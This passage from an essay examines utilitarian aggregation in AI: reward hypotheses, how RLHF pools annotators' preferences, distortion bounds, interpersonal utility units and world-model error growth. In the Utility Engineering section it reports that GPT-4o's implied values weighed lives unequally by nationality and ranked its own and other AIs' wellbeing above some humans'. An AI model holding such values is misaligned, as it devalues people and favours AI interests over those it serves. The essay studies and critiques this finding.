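In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a more general claim, the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Neither claim makes reward a measure of pleasure. Taha illustrates the difference in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* with an athlete who endures painful training to reach a goal.

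Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's claim holds. They start from preferences among lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and acts. They then prove that a reward for each step can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
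- *Transitivity*: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she weakly prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.
- *Continuity*: for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a fixed factor for that event, between 0 and 1.

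The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for a cardinal utility. The fifth lets the utility of a history break down into rewards for its separate steps.

This theorem can't refute Berlin or Chang, because it assumes completeness, which they deny. Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish being indifferent from having no preference, and mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable. But the theorem does show that having many goals doesn't by itself rule out a single scale. If someone wants a taxi to be safe, punctual and economical, and their preferences meet all five conditions, they already have an exchange rate for each pair of goals.

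Some ordinary goals break the other conditions. Suppose a hospital wants to maximize benefit while keeping expected deaths within a limit. Plan A brings 5 units of benefit and just meets the limit. Plan B brings 10 but exceeds the limit by one death, so the hospital prefers A. Plan C brings no benefit and stays one death below the limit. If the hospital tosses a coin between B and C, it gets 5 units on average and meets the limit, whereas a coin toss between A and C brings only 2.5. The hospital therefore prefers the coin toss with B, even though it prefers A to B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Limits like this are common in medicine and law, though a defender of the single scale could say that the hospital is irrational.

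Goals that depend on how events fit together cause a different problem. Suppose a host wants to serve fish at one meal and meat at the other, in either order, and the reward for each meal doesn't depend on what the host served at the other. If both orders earn the highest possible total, then serving fish twice and serving meat twice must together earn twice that total. Neither can earn more than the maximum, so both must earn exactly that much, and the rewards don't distinguish the menus the host wants from the others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and act.

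The host can solve the problem by keeping a record of lunch and making the reward for dinner depend on it. The example still matters for utilitarians who follow Edgeworth in adding up a life moment by moment, because their sum will miss goods that extend over time unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give keeping a promise as one such good that people value.

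The argument that people's choices reveal their weights can also be challenged. Wang points out that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference while deliberating. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Chang argues that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so give herself a new reason for it. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. If the student joined and committed himself to the cause, his later choices might show a steady weight on fighting for France, but he need not have had that weight when he first chose.

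Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop this into a broader case against treating preferences as basic. They propose that people evaluate options by several standards, such as beauty or honesty, weigh these against each other as far as they can in that context, and then decide. A preference results from this process, and a utility score leaves out the reasons behind it. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Whichever she chooses, we learn little about how she would weigh freedom against money when choosing a job.

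A defender could answer that a neural network also takes the context as input and can learn a different exchange rate for each kind of decision. This partly meets the objection, but the training procedure cannot record that a person has no exchange rate in some contexts, because every answer moves the scores towards one option or the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, which seems a reasonable limit. For example, a committee can set a distance penalty for allocating livers without claiming to have found the value of a kilometre.

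### Exchange rates inside language models

Researchers can also estimate the exchange rates implied by a finished language model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions of the world, drawn from a set of 500 outcomes, and asked which state of affairs each model would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers put each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility to the answers:

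$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the noise around it, and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. It still places every outcome's average on one scale, so it cannot represent a gap in preferences.

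To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve to each:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

*N* is the number of units of good X, and a_X and b_X are constants estimated from the choices. Two quantities trade evenly when their utilities are equal. By this method, ten American lives had roughly the same utility as one Japanese life for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Lives in the United States ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. The model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems ranked above that of certain people.

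The logarithm makes these ratios sound more precise than they are. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is

$$\exp\left(\frac{b_1 - b_2}{a}\right)$$

so a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio whenever the model responds weakly to numbers. On such a curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, which no utilitarian would accept. The wellbeing function of Hendrycks and colleagues was similarly insensitive to the number of lives saved. A rate of ten to one may therefore show how little the number of lives affected GPT-4o's answers as much as how strongly it favoured Japan.

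The form of the question may also have affected the result. GPT-4o could not answer that two lives were worth the same, so even a slight but consistent leaning counted as a preference. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, and they treat the exchange rates as values implicit in its choices. But the forced choice may have produced a leaning that would not affect decisions where the model could treat people equally.

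Other results suggest that the choices are more than noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers don't show that a model would act on the exchange rates for lives.

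More capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training texts overlap. If so, the rates closely fit the sceptical view, since they emerged from a mass of text without anyone choosing them. The researchers also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census profiles, which reduced the model's political bias. The new rates therefore depended on how the researchers had built the simulated citizens.

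### Keeping the goods apart

A developer who distrusts a single score can train a separate model for each good and report a list of scores, called a *vector reward*. Software can then discard every option that scores worse than some other option on every good. Wang reports that researchers did roughly this when they simulated hundreds of rules for allocating livers. They compared the rules on total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance, discarded those that did worse than another rule on all three, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

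This method rules out fewer options as the number of goods grows. If 100 options had unrelated scores on two goods, about 5 would remain on average. With five goods, about 44 would. The remaining options can also include ones that nobody would hesitate between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where both remain because the cake is better in one respect. Spizzirri adds that a system must eventually act on one of the remaining options. To choose one, it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision.

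Developers could instead rank some goods above others or set limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. Bao and colleagues recommend this for privacy, safety and legal requirements. This approach prevents a helpful answer from compensating for a dangerous one, but someone still has to set each limit. A strict ranking is also extreme, because the smallest gain in the top good outweighs any loss in the others.

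Wang proposes detecting hard choices with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that give the same goods slightly different weights. If every model ranks the same option highest, the system prefers it. If their rankings differ, the system treats the choice as hard. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for low cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A model that puts 55% of the weight on cost ranks Lisbon higher, by 6.65 to 6.35, and one that puts 45% on cost ranks Barcelona higher by the same margin. If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its cost score rises to 8.2, its total rises in both models, but the second still ranks Barcelona higher, so the choice remains hard, as in the dessert example. If the cost score rises to 9, both models rank Lisbon higher and the system no longer treats the choice as hard.

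The result depends on which weights the developer considers permissible. If the weights ranged from 40% to 60%, the choice would still be hard when Lisbon scored 9. The ensemble replaces a single disputed exchange rate with a range whose ends are just as open to dispute. Reward models can also disagree because they were trained on too little data, and their votes look the same whether the cause is that or a hard choice. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. He also says identifying a hard choice does not resolve it. Handing the choice to a person works for allocating organs but not for steering a car in traffic, and tossing a coin seems wrong for someone in the position of Sartre's student.

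Sometimes a person can avoid weighing her values against each other by looking more closely at her options. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to tell a patient bad news. Saying nothing scores 6 for kindness and 2 for honesty, and telling him scores 4 and 8. But there are several ways to tell him. Telling him bluntly might score 1 and 8, while giving him time for questions might score 7 and 8. The gentler conversation scores higher than silence on both values, so the doctor doesn't need to know how much honesty is worth in kindness.

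According to the theorem, refining an option in this way has some probability above zero of revealing an act that is best on every value. The theorem assumes that the person already gives some probability to a range of outcomes in which this happens. London and Mohseni call this condition mild, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the probability of finding such an act could be tiny. The theorem is most useful as a reason to search for better options before arguing about weights, though the search may fail. After comparing hundreds of rules for allocating livers, the researchers still had several that saved more lives only by making access less equal or transport longer.

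## Adding up the utilities of different people

A utilitarian who has an exchange rate between health and freedom still needs to know how much Ann's gain counts against Ben's loss. Developers who fit one reward model to many annotators' choices also decide this, usually without considering it. Utility again means satisfied preference, and the cases below concern outcomes that people have to share, such as a city's plans or the behaviour of a chatbot that everyone uses.

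### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose a city's residents compare two plans. For 70% of them, plan A is better than plan B by 1 unit of utility. For the other 30%, B is better by 5. If everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, people in the larger group pick A 73.1% of the time and people in the smaller group pick it 0.7% of the time. A's share of all the choices is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 = 0.514$$

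A reward model trained on these choices scores A slightly higher than B. But B has the higher average utility, because A's average advantage over B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

The minority can't change the result by caring more, because even if they pick B every time, A still gets 51.2%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the utility a population can lose this way has no limit.

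But the reward model may be right about A. The unit of utility is set by the noise in people's choices, and the minority's judgements may be less noisy. Suppose their noise is a tenth of the majority's. B is then better for them by only 0.5 of the majority's units, though they still pick it 99.3% of the time. The recorded choices are the same, but A's average advantage is now 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.55.

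So the pooled data lack both the strength of each person's preference and a way to compare units between people. Pooling hides the strength of preferences even when everyone's units are comparable. If every resident preferred A by 0.055 units, A would also get 51.4% of the choices, and in that case it would be the better plan. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the same problem arises in any model where the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the gap in utility. Even knowing everyone's preferences in full would not show how one person's units compare with another's.

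### What one score measures when people disagree

With two options, a reward model learns which one people choose more often. With more options, it learns to rank them by *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that Bradley–Terry learning produces exactly this ranking, given unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any score. Parts of the result go back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

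The proof is short. Training settles when the upward and downward pushes on every score cancel. This happens when each option's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives it might meet, equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r_y - r_z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

Here *y* is the option in question and *z* is a random alternative. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of each option's own score, so an option with a higher score must have a higher Borda score.

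Suppose 60% of a town ranks the library first, the pool second and the car park third, and the other 40% ranks the pool first, the car park second and the library third. Everyone's answers always match their ranking.

| | Against library | Against pool | Against car park | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pool | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Car park | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

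The reward model ranks the pool first and predicts that 58% of people would pick it over the library, when only 40% would. If the developer stops showing annotators the car park, the model ranks the library first. The ranking of two options can therefore depend on which other options the developer puts in the data, including near-duplicates of one of the two.

The Borda score also has a utilitarian reading. When people answer without noise and every alternative is equally likely to come up, it gives the same ranking as awarding 0 points to each person's last choice, 1 to the middle choice and 2 to the first, then averaging. The rule counts one place in Ann's ranking as much as one place in Ben's, however much either of them cares. It tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them, and Halpern and colleagues mention the standard criticism that it rewards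 bland answers. It might still be a fair compromise for a chatbot, but it maximises total utility only if each place in each person's ranking represents the same difference in utility.

Real reward models cannot set each option's score independently, because they use the same parameters to score all of them. Their rankings may therefore differ from the Borda order, and the simple linear models described earlier can even rank one option above another when everyone prefers the second.

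Disagreement can also leave nothing for a single score to fit. Here are three residents whose utilities, let us assume, are comparable.

| | Library | Pool | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 11 |

Each resident is consistent, but two of the three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the library. As with the circular choices described earlier, a Bradley–Terry model can do no better than give all three options the same score. Yet the pool easily has the highest total utility. The majority preferences can form a circle because the choices record only which option each resident prefers, not how strongly.

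A more capable network does not remove the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first arises when a network describes options too coarsely. It may describe the library and the car park identically, for example, and so have to score them alike. The second comes from circular comparisons, which no set of scores can fit. A finer description removes the first error but exposes more of the circular comparisons. In tests on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers, the first error fell and the second rose as the description became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

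### How pooling discounts strong preferences

Aouad and colleagues work out whose preferences a pooled model follows when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. If the differences between the compared options follow a bell curve, the fitted weights are proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(\beta)\,\beta\,\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

Here β is one person's list of weights and *p* is that person's chance of picking the first option in a pair. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when someone is undecided and falls towards zero as they become certain. The pooled model therefore gives less weight to people who choose decisively, whereas a utilitarian average would use β itself.

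Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that people with extremely strong preferences keep a limited influence, although the paper concludes that they are ignored in the end. As preferences become stronger, w(β) shrinks roughly in proportion, so the product levels off above zero. If Ann's gaps in utility have a standard deviation of 1, someone whose preferences are five times as strong has about 1.8 times her influence on the fitted weights, and nobody can have twice her influence. The city example fits this reading. If the reward model ignored the minority, it would predict that people choose A 73% of the time, but the actual figure is 51%.

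Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the comparison with voting exact. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on annotators' choices. Under their assumptions, the finished model gives each person the same expected utility as a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and follows that annotator's choice. The result requires that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that the model chooses between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and that users ask the same mix of questions as in training.

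The equivalence holds because RLHF makes the model's choice frequencies match the annotators' on average across questions, after weighting each question by how the two answers differ. Maximising total utility is stricter because it requires the model to pick the answer with the higher average utility on every question. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In the city, it would pick A 51.4% of the time, as the residents do, although always picking B would maximise total utility if their units are comparable.

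Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can lose almost all of the achievable utility when a small group cares intensely and a large one hardly cares. They did not find this pattern in four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In these datasets, the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable utility. People disagreed about which option was better mainly in the trolley and chatbot datasets. In the kidney and food datasets, they differed mostly in how strong their preferences were.

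That evidence is reassuring only if the estimated strengths measure how strongly people hold their preferences. The researchers estimated them from each person's choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot distinguish someone with strong preferences from someone who answers carefully.

An advantage of the lottery over a utilitarian sum is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because the lottery uses only which side people take. If a developer asked people how much they cared and added up the answers, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

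### How much utility a method can lose

Since pooled choices don't reveal the best option, theorists have asked how bad a choice based on them can be. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst population that could have produced the data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved the main bounds, which Halpern and colleagues set out. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose as follows:

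$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(r_y - r_z)\big)$$

The number η measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. Training a reward model and then fully optimising against it gives a worst-case distortion that grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion much below η/2 when η is large.

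A small example shows where such losses come from. Let η be 10. For 4.7% of people, B has a utility of 1 and A has 0. For everyone else, A has 0.01 and B has 0. The large group barely notices the difference and picks A only 52.5% of the time, but this is just enough to give A 50.03% of all choices. Average utility is 0.0095 under A and 0.047 under B, nearly five times as much. (With two options, a coin toss would always secure at least half of the best average, so the limit on every method must come from cases with many options.)

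The distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set. If everyone had 1 more unit of utility whatever the decision, the two averages would be 1.0095 and 1.047, and the distortion would be only 1.04. The utilitarian formula uses the difference between the averages, which is the same in both cases.

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit of about η/2. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats when people compare the two, rather than scoring each option. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it would choose each option a third of the time, which leaves their disagreement visible. In the city, it would always choose A, because A wins the only comparison. The method with the best worst-case guarantee can therefore still give the wrong answer in a simple case.

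Aouad and colleagues prove a stronger result under a stronger assumption. Their *sign estimator* replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of wrong predictions, so the model is trained to predict the majority's choice on each pair. It ranks options by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose A and B have the same average utility. Symmetry means that for everyone who prefers A by 2 units, someone else prefers B by 2 units, so their choices balance and A gets exactly half. Raising A's average advantage raises everyone's chance of picking A. So A gets more than half of the choices exactly when its average utility is higher than B's.

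Many standard economic models of varied tastes satisfy this assumption, and the usual loss gives biased results even when the assumption holds. But the city does not satisfy it, because 70% of people there are 1.8 units above the average and 30% are 4.2 units below. The sign estimator picks A in this case, so it fails on the sort of example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it.

They also tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without forcing symmetry. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the population fell from 12% to 8%. That is a useful improvement from changing one loss function. However, the simulation had a true average built in, including the units in which to average people's utilities.

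### Every common unit compares people

Economists often justify adding utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences meet the usual conditions for expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Developers have to choose them, and the units they choose for each person's utility affect how much that person counts in the sum.

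Assuming equal noise is one such choice. In the city, A's average advantage is −0.8 under this assumption, but changing the assumption alone could change that number, possibly to a positive one.

Another common method rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. This looks neutral because everyone's scale has the same length, but adding an option that nobody wants can change which option wins. In the first town, the library, pool and car park score 10, 4 and 0 for Ann and 5, 10 and 0 for Ben. After rescaling, Ann prefers the library to the pool by 0.6 and Ben prefers the pool by 0.5, so the library wins. Now suppose the council adds a waste incinerator to the list, which Ann scores at -20 and Ben at 0. Ann's scale now has to cover 30 units, so her preference for the library shrinks to 0.2 while Ben's preference for the pool stays at 0.5, and the pool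 wins.

Each way of making scales comparable treats some gain as worth the same to everyone.

| Method | The gain it counts equally for everyone |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with equal noise | A gap that makes someone pick the better option 73% of the time |
| Borda score, without noise | One place in a person's ranking |
| Equal ranges | The step from the worst listed option to the best |
| Equal standard deviations, as with the stated payments described earlier | A typical gap between two compared answers |
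| Weights that add up to 1 | Moving every good from its worst level to its best |

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known ways of adding up utilities, including Harsanyi's, differ only in the unit they implicitly choose. It also notes that such choices are often criticized as arbitrary. A defender of equal ranges could answer that they are a fair convention, much as Robbins accepted equal capacity for satisfaction as a convention for public finance. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it provides no evidence that Ann's best and worst outcomes are as far apart in utility as Ben's.

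The last method in the table already has a medical use. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 members of academic communities what the American system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared pairs of results for the whole system, each described by six figures, such as the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance that hearts travel. An algorithm used about 40 comparisons from each person to estimate how much weight they put on each figure. These weights predicted 76% of participants' answers to ten further questions.

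The researchers scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, then averaged them across people. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance. They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation using American data from 2019, the new policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy.

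Rescaling one person's weights doesn't change how that person ranks policies, but it can change the ranking produced by averaging several people's weights. Suppose one participant cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and access for disadvantaged patients. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weights are 0.75 for years of life and 0.25 for access, a ratio of 3 to 1. The algorithm in the study also uses a second form, in which the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, and averaging those weights gives a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. A policy that gained 10 points for years of life and lost 27 for access would raise utility under the first average but lower it under the second.

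Zilberstein and colleagues describe their average as the one that maximises welfare, but it does so only in the units fixed by the scaling. They also say other methods of aggregation are possible. There is a good case for equal weighting here, because the participants were judging what a public system should achieve, and people can claim an equal say in that. But averaging their opinions does not give the sum of the patients' own gains, which the utilitarian formula requires. A patient who needs a heart has far more at stake than a participant with a mild view about distance.

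### What the remedies add

The easiest way to recover the strength of preferences is to ask each person more than once. If the city asks every resident the same question twice, and the answers are independent, 37% will pick A both times and 35% will pick B both times. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.055 units, the results of a single question would look the same, but 26% would pick A both times and 24% would pick B both times.

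Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions on its structure. Asking people to choose the best of three options also works in some models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), however, cites a result that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. These results rest on different assumptions, but all the proposed remedies record several judgements from the same person. If units are comparable between people, this corrects the errors caused by pooling. The city's planners would learn that 70% of residents have a gap of 1 and 30% have a gap of 5, each measured against the noise in their own choices, but not whether that noise is equal across residents.

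Developers can also use the extra data to avoid a common score. Some train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Others give each user a *personal reward model*, usually by estimating a few numbers that adapt a shared model to that person. This works well when people can have different outcomes, such as a terse chatbot for Ann and a chatty one for Ben, because nobody has to add their scores together. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that personalization could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. But a city that can carry out only one plan still has to combine the personal scores, and each has its own zero and unit.

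An explicit social welfare function makes the rule of combination visible. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use one to decide whose preferences a developer should spend money on learning. In their setting, an AI model guesses most of the preference labels and humans supply the rest. They choose which labels to buy by maximising

$$J = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

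U_i measures how accurate the labels for person *i* are, and w_i is that person's fixed priority. If ρ is 1, J is a plain weighted sum. Lower values give more weight to people whose labels are less accurate. In the main experiments with ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with an accuracy of 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.8. When the researchers also doubled the priority of a chosen group and bought human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained models recovered 75% to 86% of the average accuracy lost by relying on AI labels alone. The researchers tested this method on made-up personas with synthetic preferences.

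Ding and colleagues can compare people because they define utility as accuracy, which has the same scale for everybody. Accuracy is a poor measure of wellbeing, since the same error rate might deprive one user of a good joke and another of sound medical advice. If the formula used wellbeing instead, a ρ below 1 would require more comparison between people than a plain sum, because favouring the worse off means comparing people's levels of utility as well as their gains.

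A few rules don't need people's utilities to share a unit. Halpern and colleagues mention *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Doubling all of Ben's numbers doubles the product for every option, so it cannot change which option wins. In the first town, the library scores 10 × 5 = 50 and the pool 4 × 10 = 40, whatever unit Ben uses. However, the result can depend on where each person's zero is set. If we measured Ann's utility from a point 10 units below the car park, the products would be 100 and 140, and the pool would win. Nash welfare also isn't utilitarian, since it can rank an equal distribution above an unequal one with a larger total.

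Wojtowicz and colleagues still add up people's utilities, but they set a floor for each person. The model maximises total utility while keeping everyone at or above their floor, which they show is equivalent to giving extra weight to only the people who would otherwise fall below it. One natural floor is the utility a person would get if the model answered every question by tossing a coin. Raising the worst-off person's utility as high as possible requires comparing utilities between people, but checking this floor does not, because whether someone does better than a coin toss doesn't depend on the unit used to measure their utility.

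They tried floors on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. The utilitarian model, RLHF and the lottery all left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average. The loss grew as the floor rose, and it came from protecting a small number of people. In the city, the coin-toss floor would force the council to toss a coin, because any plan chosen more than half the time leaves one of the two groups below the floor. Once the floors are met, adding up utilities still requires a common unit.

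None of these methods supplies that unit, but a rough one may be enough to make a decision. If the planners know how strong each group's preferences are, they can calculate that plan B is better whenever one of the minority's units is worth more than 0.47 of the majority's. In the first town, the library is better unless one of Ben's units is worth more than 1.2 of Ann's. Someone who believes these ratios are between a half and two can choose plan B, but cannot decide between the library and the pool.

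## Predicting the consequences of an act

Suppose the town has agreed how much one of Ben's units is worth in Ann's. It still has to predict what would happen if it built the pool, including how many people would swim and whether the council could afford to heat the water. These predictions supply the P in the utilitarian formula, whether utility means pleasure, satisfied preference or reported satisfaction.

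### How a world model makes a forecast

A world model takes a starting situation and a sequence of acts and predicts what an observer would see as a result, as *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) defines it. First, it encodes the situation by turning camera images or sensor readings into a list of numbers called a state. Then it predicts the next state from the current state and the act:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

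To forecast further ahead, the software uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Engineers call this sequence a *rollout*.

During training, a model makes every prediction from a real, recorded state, but during a rollout it makes each prediction after the first from its own previous prediction. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which describes a model of a drone with four rotors, attributes the growth of error to this difference. Each later prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong and adds a new error to the old one.

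How fast the error grows depends on how much the system amplifies or shrinks small differences. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor *g* and then adds 1 cm.

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 12 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a *g* below 1, because it ends up in the same place from slightly different starts. Weather has a *g* above 1, so a tiny disturbance can change it completely within weeks. Better models help little with systems like this. If *g* is 1.1 and engineers cut the error added at each step to a thousandth of its size, the forecast runs only about 72 steps longer before it is as wrong as the old one.

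Tests of real models show both patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compares four models, one of which had a low error over short horizons but an exponentially growing error over long ones. The errors of the other three grew much less, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at prediction, because they may have stopped tracking the particular case and predicted only how such systems generally behave. Similarly, a forecast that gives the average July temperature for every day of next July has errors that don't grow over the month.

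*PAN* (2025) reports a test in which several models simulated one to nine successive acts. All became less consistent as the number of acts rose, though at very different rates, and a model that was good at simulating single acts could still be unstable over many.

Engineers can reduce the problem by predicting compact states instead of raw images, or by using a second model that predicts further ahead at each step and so needs fewer steps. They can also correct the forecast regularly with new observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that none of these methods eliminates the problem. Correction suits a drone, which can check its position many times a second, and a policy that a government can reverse, but it comes too late for a policy that demolishes a neighbourhood.

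Current world models mostly simulate games and physical movement. *Looped World Models* (2026) reviews systems that have learned Atari games, board games whose rules they weren't given, and Crafter, a simple survival game. Researchers are also building world models for driving, robots and video. The drone in *SkyJEPA* flew outdoors although its model had trained only on simulated flights.

Human lives and societies are also harder to predict for reasons other than their length. A developer can replay a game from the same position a million times, but the town will build the pool only once. Engineers could train the drone's model in simulation because they know the physics of flight, but nobody has equations that describe how a friendship develops. Sensors also miss much of what determines whether Ann will enjoy the pool, such as her plans and the people she might meet there. To predict people,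 researchers have therefore mostly used surveys, government registers and language models.

### Who is satisfied and what would make a difference

A wellbeing predictor estimates how satisfied people in given circumstances say they are. It can do this accurately and still be badly wrong about how much an act would change their satisfaction, which is what a utilitarian needs to know.

Suppose the town already has a small pool. Half of its 1,000 residents are healthy and half are ill, and swimming raises anyone's satisfaction by 0.2 points.

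| | Swimmers | Non-swimmers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 400 people, average 8.2 | 100 people, average 8.0 |
| Ill | 100 people, average 5.2 | 400 people, average 5.0 |
| Everyone | 7.6 | 5.6 |

A predictor whose only input is whether a person swims will correctly estimate that swimmers are 2 points more satisfied. Most of this gap exists only because healthy people swim more, so if the council takes it as the benefit of swimming, it will overestimate the benefit tenfold.

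A developer who has health records can find swimming's true effect on satisfaction by comparing healthy swimmers with healthy non-swimmers, but only if the records cover everything that affects both swimming and satisfaction. If sociable people swim more and are more satisfied, and nobody recorded sociability, then data on a million more people will make the estimate more precise without removing the error. Adding variables can also hide a real effect. If swimming helps people by improving their sleep, a predictor that includes sleep quality may give swimming no weight.

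An experiment avoids these problems. If the council hands out swimming passes by lottery, the winners and losers will on average be equally healthy and equally sociable, so a later difference between them must come from the passes or from chance. Sometimes an accident does the work of a lottery, as when a pool opens in one of two similar towns. Without evidence of this kind, even a predictor that reached the ceiling set by the noise in people's answers would not show what an act changes. (An act can also change what people want, which alters their utilities as well as the outcome.)

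To choose between two acts, a utilitarian needs to know only the difference in total utility between them, since everything that would be the same under both cancels out. The council could be wrong about how satisfied each resident is now and still choose well, as long as it was right about how much satisfaction the pool would add.

### Predicting individual lives

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well anyone could predict what happens to particular families. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and had collected 12,942 variables on each family by the time the child was nine. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used these variables to predict six outcomes at age 15. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and had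 to predict the rest.

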